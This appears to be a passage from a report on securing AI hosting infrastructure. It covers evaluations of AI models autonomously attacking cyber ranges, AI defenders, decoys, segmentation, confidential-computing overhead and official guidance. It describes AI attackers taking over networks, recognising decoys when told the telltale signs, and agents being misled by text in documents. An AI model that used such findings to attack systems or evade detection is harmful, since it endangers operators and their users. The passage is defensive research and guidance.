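| The Last Ones | About 20 hosts in 4 subnets | No defenders, no penalty for setting off alerts | Claude Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs, GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 |
| MHBench | 40 networks of 22 to 50 hosts | No active defenders | Claude Sonnet 4, using Incalmo, took a key host or key data in 37 networks |
| Zero Energy | A small company network with 3 separate directories | Automatic protection on each machine, nobody responding | GPT-6.2 Astra finished 12 of 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

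The attack on The Last Ones has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Counting the completed steps shows where an attacker gets stuck. GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cautions that a model may stall because it lacks a hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan. The stall is therefore weak evidence that the next machine was well defended.

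The scores for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Each model had only ten runs, so the gap between their scores could easily be due to chance.

Incalmo is software that lets a model plan in broad tasks, such as infecting a server, while specialised programs handle the detailed commands. When the same model had to write its own commands, it succeeded in only 3 of the 40 networks. A researcher who tested only this weaker set-up could have attributed the failures to strong network defences rather than to the attacker's limitations. Incalmo's successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees, although Singer and colleagues tested it only on known flaws.

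Zero Energy is closer to a well-run company. Its administrators have a dedicated workstation, and its internal traffic is signed or encrypted. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that the designers did not plan a route through it. The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

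An operator who tested this network only against GPT-5.6 Sol would have concluded that its barriers worked. When barriers hold in a range, the operator should therefore record the attacker's name and the date with the result, and repeat the test when stronger models appear.

Two faults in the range probably helped the attackers. A mistake in the router's configuration let the models fake connections from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also turned off a set of Windows protections because they didn't work well with the range's virtual machines. One of these protects stored credentials, which is an important defence against lateral movement.

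AISI has since tested Claude Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, an openly available model, on three new ranges with stronger defences. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), neither model completed the hardest range.

### The same network with and without defenders

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker against the same networks with and without AI defenders. The defenders secured the machines, watched for intrusions and responded to them.

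| Network | Attacker's result without defenders | With defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Two MHBench networks, of 6 and 30 hosts | All of the planted targets | None, with the most effective arrangement of defenders |
| Military network | All 16 hosts | None |
| Enterprise network | Most of the hosts | 45% fewer hosts, and progress about three times slower |

These are large effects, but the defenders changed passwords, closed connections and blocked the attacker all at once, so we can't tell from the totals how much each measure contributed.

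Of two defenders compared in the enterprise network, the smaller model, alias2-mini, detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger one, Claude Opus 4.6. The attacker still took 11 of 13 hosts, as many as with no defender, because alias2-mini left the existing credentials valid and locked itself out of machines it was meant to protect.

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) repeated the enterprise exercise ten times in *Synthetic APTs*, with Opus 4.6 as the attacker. The attacker took over an average of 4.6 hosts (range 2 to 8) when Opus 4.6 was also defending, and 9.8 (range 6 to 12) when alias2-mini was defending. In one of the better defences, the defending Opus replaced all 18 passwords in the company directory before the attack began, and the attacker got no further than the two firewalls.

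In the worst result for Opus, the attacker used credentials already in the network to log in to Velociraptor, a shared service the defenders used to monitor and control the machines. The attacker controlled the whole directory within 84 minutes, and the defender never noticed. Attackers took over Velociraptor in 8 of the 10 enterprise runs. The useful fix was to change its password and restrict who could use it.

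Many of the researchers behind both experiments work for Alias Robotics, which developed alias2-mini, so they have an interest in showing that AI defenders work. But they reported the model's failures in detail, which makes the comparison more credible.

Smaller experiments have tested automatic containment alone. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) connected AI defenders to a small company network and ran a ransomware-style attack 18 times. The software accepted only responses from a fixed list. The defenders contained the attack in 13 trials. In four others, the software rejected the model's report for being in the wrong format, and in the remaining one the model chose not to act. A fixed list limits the damage a mistaken defender can do, but here it also allowed a formatting error to leave the intruder connected.

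### Flat networks and segmented ones

The simplest test of segmentation is to put the same attacker in the same network with and without firewalls between its parts. *How segmented is my network?* (2026) cites one such experiment, in which firewalls between zones reduced successful lateral movement during a simulated attack.

*Synthetic APTs* looks like a larger test of the same question. Besides the ten enterprise runs, Balassone and colleagues did ten on a military network of about 15 hosts, where gateways and virtual networks separated two organisations. The attacker compromised at least two hosts in every enterprise run. It compromised none in nine of the military runs and two in the tenth, after the defender's session had ended. Balassone and colleagues conclude that network layout was the "sole determinant" of who won.

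That conclusion is too strong. The paper calls the enterprise network flat, but it had seven segments, one more than the military network. The enterprise network also had working credentials preset on its firewalls and monitoring tools, and its users had the same passwords on several services. In most runs on the military network, the attacker never found a valid login, despite tens of thousands of guesses in some of them. The experiment can't separate the effect of the credentials from that of the layout.

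One military run is better evidence for segmentation. The attacker found valid email credentials, and the firewall still kept it from exploiting them.

The length of the sessions, about six hours each, also matters. In earlier tests without defenders, an AI attacker needed about four hours to take the whole enterprise network and about 48 hours, over several sessions, to take the military one. A barrier that delays an intruder for two days would look unbreakable in a six-hour test. Balassone and colleagues reply that their attackers had run out of ideas and were repeating old scans well before time ran out. An attacker starting a fresh session might still have found something new, since an AI model doesn't make the same choices every time.

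*Breaking Ambient Trust* (2026) reports a much cleaner comparison on a much smaller network of three virtual machines. A firewall let one user, Alice, connect to a server but blocked another, Bob. It also let Alice's and Bob's machines connect to each other, so Bob could still reach the server through Alice's machine. With only this firewall in place, all seven attacks reached the server. The researchers then added their own system, NetZone, which attaches each user's permitted destinations to their traffic as it crosses the network. After that, none of the attacks reached the server, and legitimate traffic kept 99.9% of its speed.

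Basta and colleagues found many such indirect routes in their connection graphs. The experiment shows that a network can close them without losing much speed, but not how NetZone would perform with thousands of users or against an intruder who studied it and looked for a way around it.

The segmentation vendor Zero Networks gave Claude administrator access to one exposed machine in a lab with Windows, Linux, macOS and Kubernetes systems, and let it improvise an attack. *AI attacker blocked by microsegmentation in Anthropic test* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the model extracted credentials and tried 18 routes but never reached a protected system. Zero Networks ran the test itself as a participant in an Anthropic programme, although the headline calls it an Anthropic test. It reported no runs with segmentation turned off, so the test can't show how many of the 18 routes would have worked without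 segmentation. In some runs the model identified segmentation as the obstacle and stopped trying, but a more persistent attacker might have continued.

### Decoys inside a network

Researchers have tested decoys, such as fake servers and credentials inside a network, more carefully than segmentation, partly because decoys are easy to add and remove. *Perry* (2025), a system for such experiments, ran 55 combinations of attackers, decoys and networks.

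Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, compared decoys with ordinary hardening. The target was a mock records service with a debugging page that leaked a real key. A small AI model attacked it 20 times under each of three conditions:

| Condition | Sessions in which the attacker stole the records | Sessions in which the defence cut the attacker off |
|---|---|---|
| The page leaks a real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
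| The page is removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The page offers a fake key that triggers an alarm | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the leak accounted for all of the prevention. The fake key added detection, which could matter if the attacker had other routes to try. The samples are small, and 0 successes out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 16%. The model was also far weaker than those AISI tested.

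The placement of decoys made a difference. In an earlier run, Ghifiardi left the real leak open and put decoys elsewhere on the service. The attacker took the real key and never touched a decoy. An operator should therefore remove real credentials from the places an intruder would look first, such as the environment variables of an inference server, and put a fake one there.

Legitimate AI agents complicate the use of decoys. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, an agent with a valid key found the fake one, used it instead, and lost its access. When such agents share an identity, the use of a decoy isn't strong enough evidence to revoke that identity automatically. Ghifiardi's system blocked only the client that used the decoy, and only for 15 minutes, which limits the harm from a mistaken block.

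Human attackers also react to decoys. In the Tularosa Study, professional penetration testers spent two days attacking copies of the same simulated network. Some copies had decoys, and the researchers warned some of the testers about possible deception, according to *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021). *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025) reports that testers who faced decoys without a warning set off significantly more decoy alerts than those who were warned. Testers who believed there was deception were more likely to express confusion and self-doubt. Keeping decoys secret therefore seems better for detection, though a rumour of them may unsettle an intruder.

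AI attackers can recognise decoys much more reliably when told what to look for. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an attack program that identified 97% of open-source decoy servers when its instructions listed the telltale signs, and 19% when they didn't. However, *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites a finding that agents keep acting on traps they say they have recognised.

### From a range to a real network

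Ranges can make attackers look more dangerous than they are. In The Last Ones, a model can set off any number of alerts without consequence, but a real company might disconnect it after the first alert. Zero Energy had automatic protection but no security team, and AISI had removed the models' safeguards against misuse. The goal was also narrow, since recovering one administrator credential is a shorter job than finding valuable data in an unfamiliar company and getting it out unnoticed.

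Ranges can also make networks look safer than they are. Zero Energy was small. It had no real users for an attacker to trick and none of the forgotten systems that build up in a company over the years, either of which could give an intruder another route. AISI adds that better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the models' results.

Most of these ranges imitate ordinary offices, which is the larger difficulty in applying their results to AI hosting. Zero Energy had no cloud identities, yet the intrusions at AI companies and on AI servers depended heavily on them. A barrier that slows an attacker moving between Windows desktops may not slow one who controls a pod whose token can read every secret in the cluster. The times and success rates probably won't transfer, but the findings about reused passwords and shared management tools should transfer better, because a GPU cluster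 has both.

An operator can avoid part of this problem by attacking a small copy of its own cluster, built with fake data and the real network rules. The copy will still lack real users, but its identities and connections will match those in the operator's cluster.

### What confidential computing costs in speed

Barriers also use computing power. Researchers have measured the overhead of confidential GPU mode, which protects data from an intruder on the host, by running the same model with the mode on and off.

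*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) tested models on NVIDIA's H100. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, used one H100 that had to keep swapping several models in and out of memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested the newer B200.

| Date | Hardware | Workload | Throughput lost |
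|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | H100 | Serving Llama-3.1-8B | 6.85% |
| 2024 | H100 | Serving Llama-3.1-70B | Close to zero |
| May 2025 | One H100 | Serving several models in turn, with swapping | About 31–41% |
| June 2026 | B200 | Serving, with well-configured software | About 1–3% |
| June 2026 | B200 | Serving, with standard software settings | 30–40% |

Martínez Ibarra and colleagues report 45–70% higher throughput without confidential mode than with it. They attribute the difference to the encryption and decryption needed each time a model moves onto the GPU. An operator who keeps one model loaded all day would largely avoid this slowdown.

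Asad and Grunseid found two sources of overhead on the B200. Each operation between the host and the GPU incurs an added fixed delay, and encrypted traffic between GPUs adds overhead that grows with the share of time spent on it. The GPU's own calculations are no slower. If the fixed delays added 1 millisecond per step, the server would lose about 9% of its throughput when the calculations take 10 milliseconds, but about 2% when they take 50. This probably explains why the larger model lost less in the 2024 tests. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so they may benefit from reporting low overhead, but they also published the poor results from standard settings.

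Average performance losses can understate the slowdown at busy times. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly stable gap in throughput, but the larger of its two models could reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests in confidential mode. A chatbot that runs well under light use could therefore slow down when many people use it at once.

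### The same overhead on 1,000 GPUs

Suppose a company serves models on 1,000 fully used B200 GPUs and rents each for an illustrative $3 an hour. If confidential mode reduces throughput by a fraction *p*, the company needs 1,000 / (1 − *p*) GPUs to do the same work.

| Throughput lost | Work done by the original 1,000, in GPUs | Extra GPUs needed | Extra rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 990 | 11 | $0.3 million |
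| 3% | 970 | 31 | $0.8 million |
| 30% | 700 | 429 | $11.3 million |
| 40% | 600 | 667 | $17.5 million |

A standard configuration with a 30% loss needs nearly 400 more GPUs than a good one with a 3% loss, so it is well worth paying an engineer to get the settings right. The company could also use confidential mode only where it needs it. If 100 of the GPUs handle sensitive data, even a 30% loss requires only 43 more. A fleet with spare capacity might need no extra GPUs.

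The same formula works for other kinds of isolation, but operators have to measure the percentage on their own workload. gVisor adds work to system calls, so a sandbox that opens thousands of small files is likely to slow down much more than a model server that spends most of its time on GPU calculations. A microVM takes time to start and needs memory for its own kernel. Both matter more for a tool that runs for two seconds than for a server that runs for weeks. Encrypting traffic between machines should add the most overhead in training and little for a model that fits on one server.

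### The cost in staff time

The labour that segmentation requires is probably a bigger burden than the slowdown it causes. *Why Network Segmentation Projects Fail* (2026), which surveyed people who had worked on failed projects, reports that segmentation projects often miss their goals or end before completion. It also reports that guidance on designing segments is vague, so staff have to rely on their own judgment. The survey can't be used to estimate a failure rate because it deliberately recruited people who had seen projects fail.

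Hasty hardening can also cause outages or new weaknesses. In one enterprise run in *Synthetic APTs*, the AI defender caused five incidents by tightening settings too aggressively. In another, its hardening script left a readable password on a workstation, and the attacker found and used it. Human administrators make similar mistakes under pressure. Adding barriers in a hurry also led OpenAI to pause research workloads, a disruption that no throughput measurement includes.

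## Official guidance, expert surveys and the fit with ordinary server security

Few operators can test barriers before deciding which to build, so most rely on published guidance. A good starting point for AI hosting is *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the US NSA wrote with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It is for organisations that run externally built AI systems on their own premises or in a private cloud, especially organisations that attackers have strong reasons to target. It does not cover companies that only use a chatbot hosted by another firm.

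### The 2024 guidance

The agencies' main message is that good practice for other IT systems also applies to AI systems. They recommend that the person accountable for an organisation's cybersecurity also be accountable for the security of its AI. For example, a data science team that has bought its own GPU server should work with the IT department to check that the server meets the company's usual standards. Otherwise the server could easily miss routine patches and audits.

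The agencies also tell operators to work out where the AI system sits within the existing security boundaries, and to protect the connections between it and the rest of the environment. The system's main developer should supply a threat model, which describes who might attack the system and how, so that the operator can look for gaps. A company using free software such as vLLM can hardly demand one, although vLLM's published security warnings provide some of the same information.

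The agencies recommend running models in hardened containers or virtual machines, using firewalls with allow lists, and installing GPU vendors' security updates. They also advise inspecting a new model in a separate development zone before it enters the company's main environment, keeping stored model weights in a "highly restricted zone", and requiring two people to access them.

The agencies recommend a zero-trust approach, with ways to detect and contain intruders quickly. In a major incident, the operator should be able to cut all incoming connections to the AI system at once. But that would not stop an intruder's program from sending credentials out, so the operator also needs a quick way to cut outgoing connections.

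Many of the recommendations cite CISA's general security goals, which apply to every organisation. The advice on boundaries around an AI system, for instance, cites the goal on network segmentation. The agencies evidently saw hosting AI as mostly familiar work. But the 2024 document doesn't mention AI gateways, the metadata service or AI agents, all of which were important in later intrusions.

### Guidance and standards since 2024

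CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025) divides microsegmentation into four phases. The operator chooses which resources to segment, identifies their dependencies, decides on the rules and deploys them. A company might start with its AI gateway, for example, and list the gateway's database, model providers and login service before blocking anything else. CISA adds that microsegmentation doesn't replace managing vulnerabilities and configurations. It planned a second, technical guide for the staff who implement microsegmentation.

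NIST, the US standards agency, has made less progress with its guidance for AI. It already publishes a general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a full set of controls adapted from a general baseline. NIST plans overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development.

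NIST released a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay in January 2026. In October 2026 the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed no public draft of any overlay. The main change that month was to the project's name, because an executive order required US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Operators who want to use NIST's controls have to adapt the general catalogue themselves.

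The European standards body ETSI adopted its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) in December of that year and set 30 September 2026 as the date for withdrawing conflicting national standards. The catalogue entry for the Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation behind it, so the standard doesn't seem to create a legal duty by itself. Customers can still require it in contracts.

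Two of ETSI's requirements directly limit lateral movement. An AI system may have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and someone must assess the risk of granting them. Developers must also use dedicated environments for development and model tuning, separated by technical controls. ETSI counts a company that adapts someone else's model as a developer, so this requirement can apply to quite small firms.

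If a company tunes its chatbot on confidential personnel records, then under the standard those records may exist only in the training and development environments, so an intruder on the live inference server should not find them. The rule wouldn't protect documents in the chatbot's vector database, because they aren't training data and the chatbot searches them while answering.

In May 2026 ETSI published *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform*, a technical specification covering the machines and software that host AI. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, the specification prohibits remote access to root accounts and calls for isolation between users who share a GPU. A technical specification is less formal than a European standard, but the 2025 standard also began as a technical specification.

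### Advice on AI agents

The most specific advice on agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate published with its US, Canadian, New Zealand and UK partners. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the first cybersecurity guidance on agents from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of those five countries.

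In one of its examples, an agent sorts customer support requests and looks up account details. The company adds an outside scheduling tool without properly reviewing the tool's permissions. An attacker takes over the tool, and the agent keeps relying on permission checks it made when it started. The attacker can then use sensitive account functions and, because the company has not separated its agents, move to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

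The agencies make a recommendation for each failure in the example. They advise the operator to review outside tools before use, check permissions at every request, and put high-risk agents in separate domains. They also advise giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, issuing credentials for powerful actions only when needed, and keeping logs where agents can't change them. If several agents share one key, an intruder who steals it can act as any of them, and the operator may not be able to tell which agent was compromised.

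The agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data, but they acknowledge that agents already support mission-critical work in infrastructure and defence. Operators who can't avoid using agents for riskier tasks or with sensitive data have even more reason to follow the advice on separation.

### A survey of priorities

Official guidance tends to list many measures without ranking them. Gekker and colleagues tried to rank priorities for the whole field of AI security. They interviewed five of the 30 experts they invited and drew up an initial list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) then added to the list at a workshop and scored each project's importance. Another seven experts estimated how much effort each project would take.

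The researchers also searched for existing work on each project and calculated

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (number of existing efforts + 1))

A project with nine existing efforts therefore scores a tenth as much as an equally important and difficult project with none. The table gives the scores for the priorities closest to hosting.

| Priority | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
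|---|---|---|
| Rules for what AI agents may access | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Tamper-proof hardware for model weights | 35.54 | 0.03 |
| Mathematical proof that a system prevents specific AI actions | 35.20 | 0.03 |
| Technical security standards | 32.50 | 0.54 |
| Studying how AI could attack the machines that host it | 29.13 | 0.65 |

For comparison, the highest importance score was 46.89, for a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI. The highest cost-effectiveness score was 2.29, for a shared library of security advice.

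Confidential computing had the lowest cost-effectiveness of the 20 projects with published scores. The formula measures the value of starting another project in the field, so a low score isn't a reason for operators to avoid it. Confidential computing may score badly because it takes a lot of effort or because many groups already work on it. Network segmentation is not among the final 18 priorities, perhaps because it is mature and needs little new research.

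One or two participants could also have substantially changed the order of the importance scores. Participants rated projects from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted a 4 to 10 points and a 5 to 100. In a group of ten, one person who gives a 5 instead of a 4 raises the average by nine points, and the ten highest importance scores are all within 12 points of each other.

The researchers disclose that three of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing, and that another co-founded a company that makes tools for monitoring agents. Both companies could benefit from some of the recommendations. Independent reviewers, who knew about these interests, checked the paper.

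### What agreement among experts can show

Security agencies investigate many break-ins that never become public, so their agreement on least privilege, segmentation and short-lived credentials is worth taking seriously. Their advice also fits the published intrusions and tests. But several documents that repeat a recommendation may reflect one original judgment. The same six agencies worked on both the 2024 guidance and the advice on agents. The 2024 guidance expands on a set of international guidelines from 2023, and techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reports that the European standard builds on those guidelines too.

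Agreement also can't show how much a measure helps. The 2024 guidance recommends "hardened containers or virtual machines" as if they were equivalent, but researchers' tests found an important difference between them for untrusted code. Similarly, experts can rate confidential computing as very important even though it doesn't protect against an intruder who starts inside the protected machine.

The evidence on agents is even weaker. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say methods for testing agents' security are still developing and only partly reflect real conditions. Their recommendations seem sensible, mostly because they extend measures that work for other software, but nobody has yet measured how well the full set works for agents.

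### Comparison with ordinary servers

The table sorts the main controls (security measures such as settings, rules or procedures) by how much AI changes them. The groupings are approximate, because an AI service that runs no outside code and has no agents is much closer to an ordinary web server.

| Control | Compared with an ordinary server | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strong logins for administrators | Same | A stolen administrator login is equally useful whatever the server runs |
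| Blocking access to the metadata service | Same | Any program that can reach the service may be able to get the machine's credentials |
| Short-lived credentials for programs | Same | Cloud providers issue them in the same way to AI and other software |
| A separate network for server controllers | Same | The controllers can reinstall any server |
| Secret storage | Same, but harder | An AI gateway collects many keys in one place, and some providers accept only permanent ones |
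| Default-deny egress | Same, but harder | Gateways need outside providers, and agents that browse the web contact new sites all day |
| Network segmentation | Same, but harder | Traffic between GPUs can bypass the kernel and ordinary firewalls |
| Admission control | Same, but harder | Some GPU software needs privileged access, so the rules need exceptions |
| Patching | Same, but harder | Updating a GPU driver can interrupt long training jobs |
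| Monitoring for unexpected programs | Same, but harder | Notebooks and agent sandboxes start new programs as part of their normal work |
| Checking model files before loading them | Specific to AI | A model may look like plain data but contain code |
| Isolating users who share a GPU | Mostly specific to AI | Few ordinary servers share a GPU between customers |
| Enforcing an agent's limits outside the model | Specific to AI | Text in a document can mislead a model without exploiting any software flaw |
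| Limiting how fast model weights can leave | Mostly specific to AI | The files are often so large that a slow connection delays theft by days |

Even the last group has precedents. Office documents can carry harmful code, and companies have long dealt with outsiders who trick a program into misusing its permissions. An agent differs in that almost anything it reads may influence what it does.

Most of the decisive failures at Hugging Face, such as the reachable metadata service and the missing admission rule, belong to the first two groups. An operator who buys a prompt-filtering product before fixing such problems is probably working in the wrong order.

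### Existing practice or separate zones

Some experts argue that operators need to apply existing security practice properly, under the existing security team. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners take this position in their advice on agents, arguing that AI systems run on ordinary hardware and networks and face many of the same threats as other IT. A company with one set of rules for all its systems can use the same identity checks and incident response everywhere. ETSI likewise treats AI security as part of cybersecurity.

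A separate AI security team could create new security gaps. If a workflow server retrains the chatbot every night but also sends the company's sales reports, the AI team and the IT department may each assume that the other looks after it. Separate rules also take staff time, which small companies often lack.

Others think AI systems need stricter zones of their own. An AI cluster may hold the keys to several outside services, load files that may contain programs and share a GPU with other customers, while an ordinary web server rarely does all three. Microsoft's cases show how much an intruder can gain from a single gateway, and researchers' tests show how one customer's container image can put others at risk.

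Agents strengthen the case for separation. Gekker and colleagues note that an agent may have an employee's broad permissions but act on a scale no employee could match. Security teams usually expect either many users with few permissions or a few trusted people with broad ones. An agent misled by an attacker can also choose its next steps without contacting the attacker, so a defender who watches for suspicious outside connections may miss the attack.

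"Apply existing practice properly" can also be too easy an answer. Least privilege was already old advice when Hugging Face granted administrator rights on every cluster to a single service. A separate zone limits the damage from that kind of mistake, but it adds little if the same administrator account controls both the zone and the systems outside it.

In practice, the two sides agree on most measures. The agencies that put AI under the normal security framework also want high-risk agents in separate domains and model weights in a restricted zone. Gekker and colleagues argue that AI security is more than an extension of traditional cybersecurity, but they still advise building on existing methods. Both sides would give the chatbot's inference server an identity with narrow permissions and block its unnecessary connections.

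The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether AI workloads should be separate by default. It seems better to decide by what a workload does than by whether it uses AI. A server that answers questions with one trusted model can reasonably share a cluster with other applications. A gateway that holds provider keys, a worker that opens strangers' files and an agent that runs its own code should each have a separate zone. One security team can manage all of them, as long as it doesn't use a single account with full access to everything.

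### An order of work for a small firm

Suppose a firm has two administrators and one chatbot on a rented cloud machine. It could work in this order:

1. Decide whether to host the model at all. A model run by an outside provider saves the firm from looking after GPU drivers, model files and an inference server. The firm still has to protect its documents and the provider's key.
2. Put one person in charge and list every part of the service, including the worker that processes documents and any scheduled jobs.
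3. Take everything that doesn't need public access off the internet, and require a login for the rest. This mainly prevents the first break-in, but it is cheap and leaves fewer footholds.
4. Remove administrator rights from the chatbot's identities, replace permanent keys where possible and set a spending limit with each provider.
5. Block all outgoing connections that the chatbot doesn't need. These include the metadata service, unless the chatbot gets its own narrow identity there.
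6. Run containers without special privileges, and load only model formats that can't contain code.
7. Try a few forbidden connections from inside the chatbot's container, then plant a fake key that triggers an alarm.

Most of these steps involve changing settings rather than buying new products. Permissions come before network rules because a stolen credential may work from anywhere, while a network rule protects only the systems behind it. The firm can probably postpone confidential computing and detailed segmentation of its office network until it has finished the list.

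The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list several things the firm should have in place if it later adds an agent, including least privilege, expiring credentials, a sandbox and a tested incident response plan. They recommend starting with limited access and expanding it gradually. For instance, the leave-balance tool could begin with read-only access and get permission to send email only after the firm has watched it work for a while.

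### An order of work for a large operator

A large operator with several clusters, its own training and customers' code has more shared systems to worry about. It could begin with those:

1. Find the credentials and services that connect many systems, such as an administrator account for every cluster or a common package service. Split them up or restrict them, because one failure there can undo many other barriers.
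2. Move untrusted code away from anything valuable. A separate kernel is the minimum.
3. Apply admission rules and block the metadata service across every cluster. A central rule protects new workloads as well as existing ones.
4. Follow CISA's four phases of microsegmentation, one group of systems at a time. Gateways and secret stores are good places to start.
5. Check the networks that ordinary firewalls don't cover, including those for server controllers and traffic between GPUs.
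6. Automate the isolation of single pods, and make sure that serious alerts reach someone at night and on weekends.
7. Hire outside testers to attack the result from a realistic foothold, and repeat the test when stronger AI attackers become available.

An operator that trains valuable models should build the restricted zone for their weights alongside the first two steps. Thieves need to copy the weights only once, and the operator can't revoke a stolen model as it can a stolen key.

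Several teams can work on different steps at once, but the second step shouldn't wait for the fourth. Mapping a large network's connections may take months, and in the meantime customers' code could still be running beside production credentials. If the operator can't move that code quickly, it can remove the credentials from those machines first, or pause the riskiest workloads, as OpenAI did.
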